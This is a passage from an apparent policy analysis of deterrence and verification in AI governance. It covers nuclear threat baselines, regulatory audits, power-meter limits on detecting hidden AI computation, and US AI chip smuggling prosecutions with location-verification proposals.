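The calculation assumes that a cheater who gets caught has to give up the gain, but often it won't. A company may have used the hidden training run to win customers who then stay, and a state's scientists keep what they learned from the run. If the cheater keeps the gain either way, cheating pays whenever *G* > *pL*. The company's break-even chance of detection rises only from 20% to 25%. But even certain detection can't deter the state, because its $5 billion gain is more than its $200 million loss.

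A company may also lose less than the law provides. A start-up worth $30 million can't lose $200 million, so its break-even point for the same $50 million gain is about 63%. A regulator may catch a company and then do nothing, because the company is politically popular or the case is hard to prove, so whoever sets the penalty needs to consider who will impose it.

Deterrence depends on the potential cheater's estimate of *p*, so a regulator that catches 40% of cheats gets little deterrence if companies think the figure is 5%. The person who decides to cheat may also face different stakes from the company. A manager who earns a bonus for an early release and changes jobs the next year may never be affected by the fine.

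Inspections also harm honest companies when they wrongly flag them. Suppose a regulator inspects 1,000 companies, ten of which are cheating. If the inspections catch half of the cheats and wrongly flag 1% of the honest companies, they will flag about five guilty companies and ten innocent ones. More sensitive inspections would raise *p*, but they might also increase the number of false accusations, which the formula does not include.

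Finally, *G* is what the cheater gains, which may have little to do with the harm to everyone else. A company might save $1 million by skipping a safety measure and cause a disaster. Deterring 95% of companies from cheating could be a good result for tax collection, but it could be a terrible one here because the remaining 5% could still cause disasters.

### The attacker an operator must withstand

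The deterrence condition is most useful when the regulated party might cheat. Policy writers also have to decide how much a company must do to protect the public from outsiders and its own staff. Nuclear regulators do this with a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers a facility's operator must be able to withstand.

*National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a nonbinding 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains how a government writes a design basis threat. It describes an adversary by motivation, intent and capability, and lists several characteristics that RAND's tiers lack, such as persistence, aversion to risk and willingness to die.

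Officials begin by collecting information on every credible threat, including capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Next they exclude adversaries who couldn't cause unacceptable harm or don't want to. They must not count existing security as a reason to exclude an adversary, because the operator might remove that security once the official threat no longer requires it. The IAEA also urges caution about excluding a highly capable adversary just because it seems to lack a motive, and tells officials to record the reason for every exclusion.

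The officials then group the remaining adversaries into types. They shouldn't just combine the most extreme features of each, because the attacker in the document has to be credible. Preparing for a group with an army's weapons, a spy agency's patience and a suicide bomber's devotion wastes money if no such group could exist.

Officials then make political judgments. They may assume a stronger attacker to allow for gaps in intelligence or to keep up public confidence, or a weaker one because further protection would burden society more than it would help. The guide includes a model form with blanks for the number of attackers, whether their funding is low or high, whether an insider helps them actively or passively, and whether they are willing to kill. It suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, for example, or sooner if events change the threat.

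The upper limit is probably the most useful part for AI policy. The government sets a level of attacker capability above which it takes primary responsibility, because no operator could reasonably be expected to cope. The operator may still have to help. An AI law could likewise require companies to withstand OC3 operations and give the government primary responsibility for OC4 and OC5. This would be more realistic than requiring a company to stop every foreign intelligence service, and stricter than letting it choose which attackers to prepare for.

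The analogy is imperfect because soldiers can arrive at a nuclear plant while the thieves are still cutting through a wall, but someone who has copied a model's weights may be beyond reach before anybody notices. The government would therefore have to do much of its share in advance, for example by passing on intelligence, vetting staff or testing the company's defenses.

Secrecy is another difficulty. The IAEA says that governments should treat a design basis threat as sensitive information, since it would show attackers how much force they need. If AI policy did the same, legislators and outside experts would have to judge a security rule without seeing the assumption about attackers it is based on.

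The approach also has critics within the nuclear field. In *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, Kuperman and Kirkham (2013) reviewed criticisms of the American version, including doubts that the official threat was adequate. They also asked whether that threat should vary among high-value targets, and considered alternatives including tiered threat levels, a stronger security culture, and game theory.

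The American military has faced a similar problem with its computer systems. In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, sorts attackers into six tiers by the investment each requires. Attackers in Tiers I and II mainly use known flaws, and the board reported that ready-made attack toolkits cost $40 to $4,000. Those in Tiers III and IV can discover new flaws. Those in Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and several years *creating* flaws in otherwise well-protected systems, for instance by tampering with hardware before delivery.

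The board concluded that protecting every military system against the top tiers was "neither feasible nor affordable." It recommended ordinary defenses against the bottom two tiers, further measures such as limiting the damage against the middle two, and deterrence against the top two.

The board thought that deterrence could work against the most capable attackers because they were a few states with a lot to lose. Terrorist groups and lone attackers have far less capability, but the board expected that nothing would deter some of them. A policy writer who knows only an attacker's tier therefore can't tell whether the threat of punishment will deter them.

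### What regulators find when they check

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares American security rules in nuclear power, chemicals, health care and several other industries. The rules are based on very different assumptions about how far the companies they cover can be trusted.

Nuclear operators have to report performance figures and any event that could compromise security. The regulator then directs its inspections toward operators with repeated or serious problems, so it relies only partly on what operators tell it.

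The rules for chemical facilities applied only to sites that held certain quantities of dangerous substances. Each site had to assess its own weaknesses and write a plan to meet 18 security objectives, and officials reviewed the plan. The program's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce the rules. In the formula, *L* has dropped sharply, and better inspections would not make up for that drop.

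Federal health privacy law covers more than a million organizations. In the early years, the government relied mainly on these organizations to assess their own compliance. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 even as complaints rose. At one point there were only 60, or one for more than 16,000 organizations.

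Similarly, the Pentagon let defense contractors certify their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 showed that those sampled had not consistently put the required measures in place. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to qualify for contracts.

Mitch and colleagues conclude that self-assessment alone isn't enough, and their examples support this well. But a party can fail an audit without cheating. Small health care providers told government reviewers that they struggled with the required risk assessments because they lacked the expertise. A missing safeguard doesn't show whether a party is covert or confused. A fine may deter a company that lied, but a small clinic may need a template and some advice. Auditors in many of these industries give such help as well as checking compliance.

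Independent checks can fail too. Companies that handle payment cards have their networks scanned for weaknesses, but when researchers tested the scanning tools, some did not consistently detect known flaws. Some companies had received certificates despite serious unresolved weaknesses. This means *p* can be much lower than one would estimate from the number of inspections.

Regulators punish violations with fines, withdrawal of licenses or contracts, and publicity. Fines usually rise with the seriousness of the violation, and some laws reserve criminal charges for deliberate misconduct. For years, an industry group ran a voluntary system of standards for the electric grid without such powers, and some companies didn't fully comply. The group itself lobbied for a law, passed in 2005, that let it impose penalties.

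These cases are better evidence about compliance than about security. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to determine which approach protects companies best, and they warn that some features of each regime may reflect political bargains.

### The case for assuming good faith

Most regulated companies probably follow most rules most of the time, often out of habit, professional pride or concern for their reputation. A regulator who treats them all as suspects spends money watching companies that would have complied anyway. In 1992 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed responsive regulation, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a license if the company keeps breaking the rules. Most cases never get past persuasion, which works better because companies know that harsher measures are available.

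Responsive regulation is a good answer to the charge that assuming compliance is naive, since it requires trust only at the start. But the regulator can't escalate against violations it never discovers, so someone still has to check. The health care audits suggest that trusting self-assessments for too long can hide a lot of noncompliance. Responsive regulation also treats a company's first offense fairly mildly, which is reasonable for a late form but much less reasonable if the offense is releasing a model that helps people make weapons.

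Arms control offers another argument for moderation. In the 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze defended a standard of "effective verification," which required inspectors to detect any militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The treaty could still work if inspectors missed a few hidden missiles that made no difference to the military balance.

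The standard fits the deterrence formula because a cheater who is denied the benefit forfeits *G*. It also requires the drafter of an AI agreement to state how long a violation takes to become dangerous. Effective verification requires less than certainty, but a proposal can easily fail to provide it. If a secret training run takes four months and inspectors visit every six months, a state could start and finish one between visits. Inspectors might find conclusive proof at the next visit and still be too late.

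Worst-case assumptions also cost money. Aumann and Lindell proposed modeling parties as covert partly because protection against malicious ones is often excessive and expensive. A treaty that required perfect detection might never be signed, and a security rule written for OC5 attackers could drive every small developer out of business.

The Defense Science Board suggests protecting only a small part of the system against the strongest attackers. In its example, the military keeps about 20 aircraft isolated from the rest of a fleet of several hundred. An AI rule could likewise assume the strongest attackers only for the few models whose theft or misuse would do the most damage. The threat model still has to consider the worst case, if only to decide where preparing for it is worthwhile.

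Suspicion may also make companies feel accused and share less with regulators. Mitch and colleagues count consultation and transparency among the principles that make a regime seem legitimate and improve compliance. However, if every company is subject to random inspections, none is singled out as a suspect. Honest companies also have a reason to want these inspections, because security is expensive and they will be more willing to pay for it if they trust that their competitors have to pay too.

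### Do security people exaggerate?

The hacker slogan "POC or GTFO" means roughly that anyone who claims to have found a flaw should show a proof of concept or go away. Some members of LessWrong have used it to criticize security thinking more broadly. They argue that security people have an incentive to list everything that could go wrong, because others forget the warnings that come to nothing and remember the ones that come true. People also notice the company that suffers a break-in and overlook those that don't. Outsiders constantly deride companies' security standards, even though online banking works nearly all the time.

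The criticism is fair when someone asserts a specific flaw. "Bad actors could exploit this" isn't a threat model, so a policy writer who claims that companies will evade a reporting rule should be able to describe one evasion from start to finish, including who falsifies which figure and what they gain.

A confident claim that a rule has no flaws is less persuasive when it comes from the rule's designer. Programmers have often declared their software secure and soon learned otherwise, so a skeptic can reasonably doubt such a claim without having found a flaw. Security engineers sometimes act before anyone has demonstrated an attack. Mozilla's developers treat certain Firefox crashes as security problems before anyone has built an attack, because attackers have exploited so many similar crashes. Cryptographers held a conference on resisting quantum computers in 2006, when the relevant quantum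 method had factored no number larger than 15.

The record of earlier rules can serve the same purpose in policy. The audits of health care organizations and defense contractors are reason enough to ask for an independent check when a plan lets AI companies certify their own security, even if no AI company has been caught lying.

The computer scientist James Mickens made a funnier version of the complaint in a 2014 essay. He divides attackers into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. He argues that a good password and some care with email will probably be enough against everyone else, but that elaborate defenses are pointless because nothing will work against the Mossad.

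For an individual, this is mostly good advice. It works less well for a government, which has its own intelligence service and has to worry about everyone in between, such as crime syndicates, bribed employees and the company with $50 million to gain from a false report. Ordinary defenses are useful even against the strongest states. The Defense Science Board observed that the most capable attackers use the simplest methods that will work, partly to avoid exposing their best ones. If the simple methods stop working, each attack takes more resources, so a state will probably attack fewer targets.

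## What happens to a verification proposal when the monitored party cheats?

Two rival governments that agree to limit the size of their AI models will probably keep the promise only if each can check on the other. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, and most look good as long as the monitored party cooperates. When it doesn't, some methods remain much more effective than others. Researchers have now measured how effective one method, metering electricity, remains in that case.

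*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how the checks would work together. It calls the monitored party, which may be a company or a government, the prover, and the party that checks it the verifier. The prover would declare which large collections of AI chips it owns and what it used them for. These declarations would include valuable secrets such as model weights, so the verifier would examine them inside secure systems that release little more than a verdict.

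The verifier then has to establish four things:

- The prover really did the work it declared.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The declared data centers did no other large-scale work.
- The prover has no undeclared data centers.

A cheater needs only one way to avoid detection. Suppose the verifier would catch 90% of false declarations, 90% of rule-breaking in declared work, 80% of undeclared work in known data centers, and 30% of secret data centers. A sensible cheater would build a secret data center, so the whole system would catch about 30% of cheats, even though the four rates average above 70%. Raising either of the 90% rates to 99% would add almost nothing. Baker and colleagues note that this is a simplification. For example, a secret data center may cost too much, or a cheater may combine small violations of several kinds.

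The proposal describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four points: security features built into AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure properties such as power draw, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. It addresses only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

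### Who is cheating?

Baker and colleagues judge each method by how likely it is to quickly detect a violation by "a highly motivated major government." Their running example is an agreement between the United States and China. They also assume that the companies that design, make, rent out and use the chips may all be helping their government cheat.

This assumption is unusually hostile, even by the standards of computer security. Several of the security experts interviewed said it differed from their usual threat models, because a security engineer can normally trust somebody, such as the chip's manufacturer. If the verifier could trust the counters inside an AI chip, it could use them to see how much work the chip had done and wouldn't need separate sensors. Much of the proposed equipment is needed only because the verifier can't rely on that kind of trust with this opponent.

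Chip prices give a rough idea of what a cheating government could afford. Baker and colleagues price Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, at $30,000, so 10,000 of them would cost $300 million before buildings and electricity. RAND's highest tier of attacker, OC5, spends up to $1 billion on one operation. A government that cared enough could therefore buy a secret cluster of this size and have most of that budget left.

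Defeating a chip's security features may cost far less. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high-level security certification. Repairs are expensive because engineers often can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

Money is less useful for keeping people quiet. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Governments could set up whistleblower programs and interviews fairly quickly, and both rely on the difficulty of getting that many people to keep a secret. But a state can restrict the secret work to a small, vetted group that it watches closely. Baker and colleagues also expect that AI may reduce the number of people needed.

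The paper proposes six layers of protection and outlines a plausible answer to every problem it identifies. Even so, it concludes that a cheater could probably get around the chip features and the external devices until much more research is done.

### Finding the data centers nobody declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, including the six-layer one, and finds that they focus more on keeping monitored facilities within the rules than on finding facilities outside the system. It also argues that finding hidden facilities is the part most likely to fail as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls.

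A facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. One researcher's classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images, but missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter container and has no distinctive external features. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 chips if nobody is trying to hide them.

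Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if somebody is trying to conceal them, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Ownership records narrow the possibilities a little. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

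The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study based on public information, and intelligence agencies may well do better. A hidden cluster of 3,000 chips counts as large-scale under Baker and colleagues' definition, but if the figure is roughly right, satellites could not reliably find it. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement and rely more on whistleblowers, intelligence and tracking chips from the factory onward. If the tracking worked perfectly, the verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

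### Why a power meter looks promising

Even if the verifier knows about every data center, it still has to check that none of them is doing undeclared work. Measuring electricity use is an attractive way to do this. Every operation a chip performs takes energy, so the total energy limits the total amount of work. The meter can sit on the power cable, outside any chip or software the prover controls, and engineers could add it to existing data centers.

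The evidence from cooperative tests is encouraging. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They showed that an outside observer could identify the type of work from these recordings. They then made 680 more recordings while trying four ways of disguising training as ordinary use of a finished model. They describe these attempts as a first look, not a comprehensive test against an adversary.

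In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much computation took place, whatever its type. Researchers who run a known program can measure how much power it draws. A verifier has to infer the computation from the power draw, which is consistent with more than one answer.

An inspector would have the same problem with a car if they could measure the fuel it used but had no odometer. Suppose a driver declares a trip of 500 kilometers, and the inspector finds that the car used 50 liters. That fits the declaration if the car burned 10 liters per 100 kilometers, but it also fits a trip of 1,000 kilometers at 5 liters per 100. The inspector can't tell which trip took place without knowing how efficiently the driver drove.

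For a chip, the relationship is

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

where *P* is the power, *F* the number of operations per second, *r* the energy each operation takes, and *P*₀ the overhead, such as cooling and the power an idle chip draws. The verifier sees only *P*. The energy per operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values, where the chip stores them and the voltage it runs at. The prover controls all of these, and the meter records none of them.

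### How much could the prover hide?

Kimpson and colleagues let the verifier assume two things and leave everything else up to the prover. The first assumption is that the prover can't forge the power meter's readings. They also ignore random measurement error, which averages out over time. The second assumption is that the declared work really ran. A power meter can't confirm this, so the verifier needs another method, such as rerunning part of the work. The result for power therefore depends on someone having already solved the problem of false declarations.

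β is the largest amount of hidden computation that the verifier can't exclude, divided by the most computation the machine could have done in the same period using the declared number format. If β is 0.5, the prover could have used the equivalent of half the machine for something else without the meter showing it. β can be greater than 1 because a chip can perform more operations per second in some number formats than in others.

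Two limits determine β. One is energy. The verifier can raise an alarm only if the chip used more energy than the declared work could honestly have taken, since a stricter test would accuse honest provers. Any gap between the least and the most that the declared work could have taken is therefore available for hidden work:

β(energy) = *h* × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / *r*ₕ + Δ*E*₀ / (*r*ₕ × *C*ₘₐₓ)

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the most and least energy per operation that this work could need, and *r*ₕ is the least energy per operation that hidden work could need. Δ*E*₀ is the uncertainty about the overhead, and *C*ₘₐₓ is the machine's total capacity. The number of operations the prover could hide is the verifier's uncertainty about the energy divided by *r*ₕ.

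The other limit is capacity, because hidden work also needs time on the machine:

β(capacity) = (1 − *h*) × γ

where γ is how many times faster the chip can run in the hidden work's number format than in the declared one. β is the smaller of the two results. A machine that does more declared work offers more cover but has less time to spare, so the worst case for the verifier lies somewhere in between.

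Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. The declared work took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and hidden work could take as little as 0.51. The overhead term came to about 0.26. The worst case occurs when declared work takes up 42% of the machine:

β(energy) = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

β(capacity) = (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

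The verifier can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared format. The figure would be less favorable to the verifier if no one had confirmed the number format of the declared work.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound. It assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value that best suits the cheater, and perhaps no real machine could reach all those values at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran honest and cheating schedules that used the same total energy. The cheating runs passed the verifier's test while hiding up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true worst case on this hardware is between 0.41 and 1.16. Even if it is 0.41, a meter alone would not deter a covert party, which cheats only if it expects not to get caught, from cheating within that margin.

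### What each added assumption buys

The verifier can do better if it knows more. Each row of this table keeps everything in the rows above it.

| What the verifier adds | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| A trusted meter and a confirmed number format for the declared work | 1.16 |
| Rerunning the declared work on its own hardware, while observing the operating conditions of the prover's chip | 0.34 |
| Assuming that hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as two realistic AI workloads | 0.071 |
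| Assuming that the chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The verifier can rerun the work to learn how much energy it should have taken, which removes most of the uncertainty. But the verifier also needs to know the clock speed of the prover's chip, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of establishing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1, and rerunning the work is almost no help. The 0.34 figure also depends on the verifier's hardware closely matching the prover's. With the larger mismatch that Kimpson and colleagues suggest for chips from different makers, it would be about 0.54.

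The biggest proportional improvement, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the cheater wants to do useful computation, not from new equipment. The operations that use the least energy on a chip compute nothing useful, so a prover secretly running an AI model will probably have to spend more energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues measured two versions of a component from a real language model and used the lower energy figure. They present this as a case study and don't claim that all useful work needs at least that much energy. A verifier that quotes the 0.059 without this condition is claiming more than they found.

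Whether a given β is low enough depends on the size of the facility. Suppose, for illustration, that the figures for one chip applied to a whole data center of 10,000 chips. A β of 0.41 would leave room to hide the work of 4,100 chips, which is large-scale by Baker and colleagues' definition. A β of 0.059 would leave room for the work of 590 chips, too little to count as large-scale. But in a data center of 100,000 chips, even a β of 0.059 would leave room for the work of 5,900. Kimpson and colleagues offer no formula for a whole facility, where the prover could also choose how to divide the work among its chips.

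Other features of the experiment probably make the results too favorable to the verifier. The researchers couldn't vary the chip's clock speed, as a prover could, and they read energy use from the chip's own counter. A meter on the power cable would also pick up cooling and other equipment, which adds uncertainty. But the researchers used only the total energy. A verifier could also study how the power changes from moment to moment, or combine the meter with other sensors. For example, an antenna near the chips might reveal the clock speed.

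*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a different approach. The verifier keeps a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of the data center, and the prover later has to show that its declared work matches the fingerprint. This avoids estimating computation from energy use, but the verifier has to be sure that it captured all the traffic.

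### Ready to use, but against whom?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring AI computing, verifying claims about it and enforcing rules on it. The paper rates each mechanism on a four-point scale, and some receive more than one rating because they have simpler and more ambitious versions.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' billing records, physical inspections, rough power monitoring |
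| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Identity checks on cloud customers, a registry of chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but nobody has a working prototype | Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Chips that start a training run only when several parties approve |

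The top level also includes software that recognizes AI training from a computer's activity, analysis of trade data, cloud companies' power to refuse customers, export controls, and licensing based on companies' own reports.

The scale mainly measures how close a mechanism is to working at all, so a high rating doesn't mean the mechanism can withstand a determined opponent. Software that recognizes training, for example, has reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of AI model. Ansari rates it as deployable now in cooperative cloud data centers, but only as near-term where operators try to evade it, because nobody had systematically tested that case. Researchers have since begun to test it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) extends detection to operators who try to deceive the software, and Kimpson and colleagues report that existing classifiers of this kind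 lose accuracy when operators disguise the work.

Ansari finds similar weaknesses elsewhere:

- Power monitoring can't by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and no published study gives its rate of false alarms.
- Billing records and identity checks cover only customers who rent computing power. They miss a company or government that owns its data center, and no single cloud company sees the whole picture when a customer uses several.
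- The performance counters already built into AI chips are the cheapest basis for counting operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary. Engineers designed them for finding faults, not for resisting tampering.
- Secure areas inside chips protect cloud customers' data from other people. Their designers generally didn't plan for sophisticated physical attacks, and a prover has the chip in its own building.

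Ansari judges such weaknesses against three kinds of opponent. Commercial companies would mostly look for flaws in software and reporting rules, and existing security techniques could in principle stop them. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack some chips physically. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter it, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. The greater danger is that a state tampers with the design or the factory, so that every chip is compromised from the start.

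For this reason Ansari would accept hardware that can be tampered with, as long as companies and private groups would lose more by cheating than by complying, and a state that tampered would leave evidence for inspectors to find. Like other deterrents, the threat of detection works only if the state fears exposure and inspectors find the evidence in time.

The mechanisms a treaty between many states would need most are among the least mature. Ansari puts six at the core of such a treaty, but the summary table lists only physical inspection as deployable now, and inspectors can't be everywhere all the time. Mechanisms built into chips could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The ratings are one author's reading of published research, and secret work may be further along.

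Ansari rated rough power monitoring as deployable, and seven months later Kimpson and colleagues found that power alone constrains hidden computation only weakly. Both can be right, because a meter that catches an honest company's reporting mistake may miss a government's deliberate fraud. A claim that monitoring works is therefore meaningful only if the writer names the opponent. A proposal could say in one sentence that power meters would expose a data center that uses far more electricity than its declared work could need, but would not on their own expose a government that controls the chips and plans around the meter.

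## What has AI chip smuggling shown about rules that rely on declarations?

Since 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers have made large profits by getting around the restrictions, and some have ended up in court. This is probably the closest thing AI policy has to a field test against real opponents, whereas the evidence on power meters comes from laboratories where researchers played the cheater. The test is imperfect because nobody can count the smuggled chips or see what would have happened under a different rule.

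### Where the rule depends on the buyer's word

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. As Epoch AI recounts, Commerce tightened and widened them in October 2023. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia developed to comply with the earlier limits. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the US government still allows Nvidia's more powerful H200 into China case by case.

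A company in Malaysia may be able to buy chips that a company in Shanghai can't. The export paperwork includes an end-use and end-user statement, which declares who will use the chips and for what. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how a reviewer could compare this statement with the license, the invoice and the shipping records. This would catch careless lies, but smugglers can forge documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures, so Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness.

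Nvidia often doesn't deal with the final user. It sells some chips directly and others through companies that build servers. Those companies may sell to distributors, which usually sell to resellers. There are only a few big distributors, but there are many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They must make inquiries when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are liable too, but American investigators may need another government's help to see their records.

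A seller's liability therefore depends on what it knows, and much of what it knows comes from the buyer. Nvidia's chief executive wrote in his December 2026 Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), that he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. At the same hearing, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, which NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes as his first such acknowledgment. Both statements can be true, since a seller can sincerely believe all its customers and still supply a smuggler.

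### How many chips got through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has twice estimated how many controlled AI chips are smuggled into China. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China that year. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

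The later estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The model covers two routes: shell companies that buy fairly small lots from resellers, and working cloud companies that act as fronts for larger orders. Where possible, the researchers based inputs such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders on known cases. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 Nvidia H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

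At these volumes, smuggled chips would have supplied between 1% and 40% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. A policy writer could cite the low end of that range to argue that the controls worked or the high end to argue that they failed. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview, Tavenner mentions an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025 together. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten schemes, and any total beyond those is an extrapolation.

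### Three prosecutions

In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors alleged that the group exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips, received about $3.9 million from China, and used a Florida company that presented itself as a real estate business. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments.

The next month the department announced that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a much larger scheme. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. More than $50 million of the money came from China.

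The largest case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the American server builder Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to send AI chips to China. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* puts the value at $2.5 billion. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary, the indictment alleges that the men had already shipped the real servers when inspectors came to look for them. It also alleges that the scheme involved non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection.

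If the allegations are true, the case shows a weakness in inspections as well as declarations. The government sent an inspector, who compared stickers with a list, but the cheater controlled the stickers. The trick wasn't new. Allen's 2025 *Written Testimony* to a House committee quoted a December 2024 news report that smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection had copied serial numbers onto other servers.

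Declarations are still useful. A buyer who signs a false statement leaves evidence, and an inspector needs a record of how many chips there should be to tell that any are missing. BIS's records are weak here because they show how many chips a company has received over time, and most companies don't have to keep inventory logs of the chips they have on site now.

### What kind of attacker is a smuggler?

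The people in these cases had legitimate businesses or could appear to. They were after money, and nothing in the charges suggests they needed to hack anything. In a 2023 analysis, CNAS likewise found that most smuggling seemed to be the work of independent entrepreneurs, although it expected larger and better organized efforts later.

CNAS cites a press report of a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At the $30,000 price that Baker and colleagues use, the chips alone would cost $72 million, leaving $48 million for the rest of the servers, transport, middlemen and profit. CNAS puts the likely profit from just three reported cases at $140 million, more than double the $55 million that BIS had for a year of export enforcement.

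Large fines may not deter such a smuggler, because a shell company with an empty bank account can't pay them and its owner may live where American prosecutors can't easily make an arrest. CNAS estimates that each of several documented cases could have led to penalties of over $200 million. With an average profit of about $47 million, smuggling would lose money on average once the chance of getting caught passed roughly 19%, if the penalties were collected.

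The larger schemes loosely match RAND's OC3, the tier for crime syndicates and insiders, though RAND designed its tiers for the theft of model weights. The smugglers handled far more than OC3's $1 million budget, but much of that was the customer's money passing through. They also seem to have had less technical skill than the tier implies. The Florida group allegedly got 400 chips out with four people, a false company description and at most modest resources. Opponents far less capable than a state were able to defeat the declarations.

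### Timing a chip's reply

The main proposed remedy is to verify a chip's location through the chip itself. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key that it uses to prove its identity. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is unpredictable, the chip can't prepare its reply in advance.

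A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. It has to travel both ways, so the greatest possible distance is

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2

where *t* is the reply time in milliseconds and *d* is in kilometers. A chip that replies in 10 ms is at most 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and both network equipment and the chip's own calculation take time. All these delays make a chip look farther away than it is. Someone who wants to deceive the server can add more delay, but making a distant chip answer too soon is much harder.

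Signals travel at up to 200 km per millisecond through glass fiber, but radio signals travel through air at nearly 300, so a cautious verifier would use the higher figure if an opponent could build a fast radio link. If the landmark is in Singapore, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory is the southern tip of Hainan, a little under 2,000 km away.

| Reply time | Greatest distance through fiber | Greatest distance by radio | Does this rule out Hainan? |
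|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | No |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | No |

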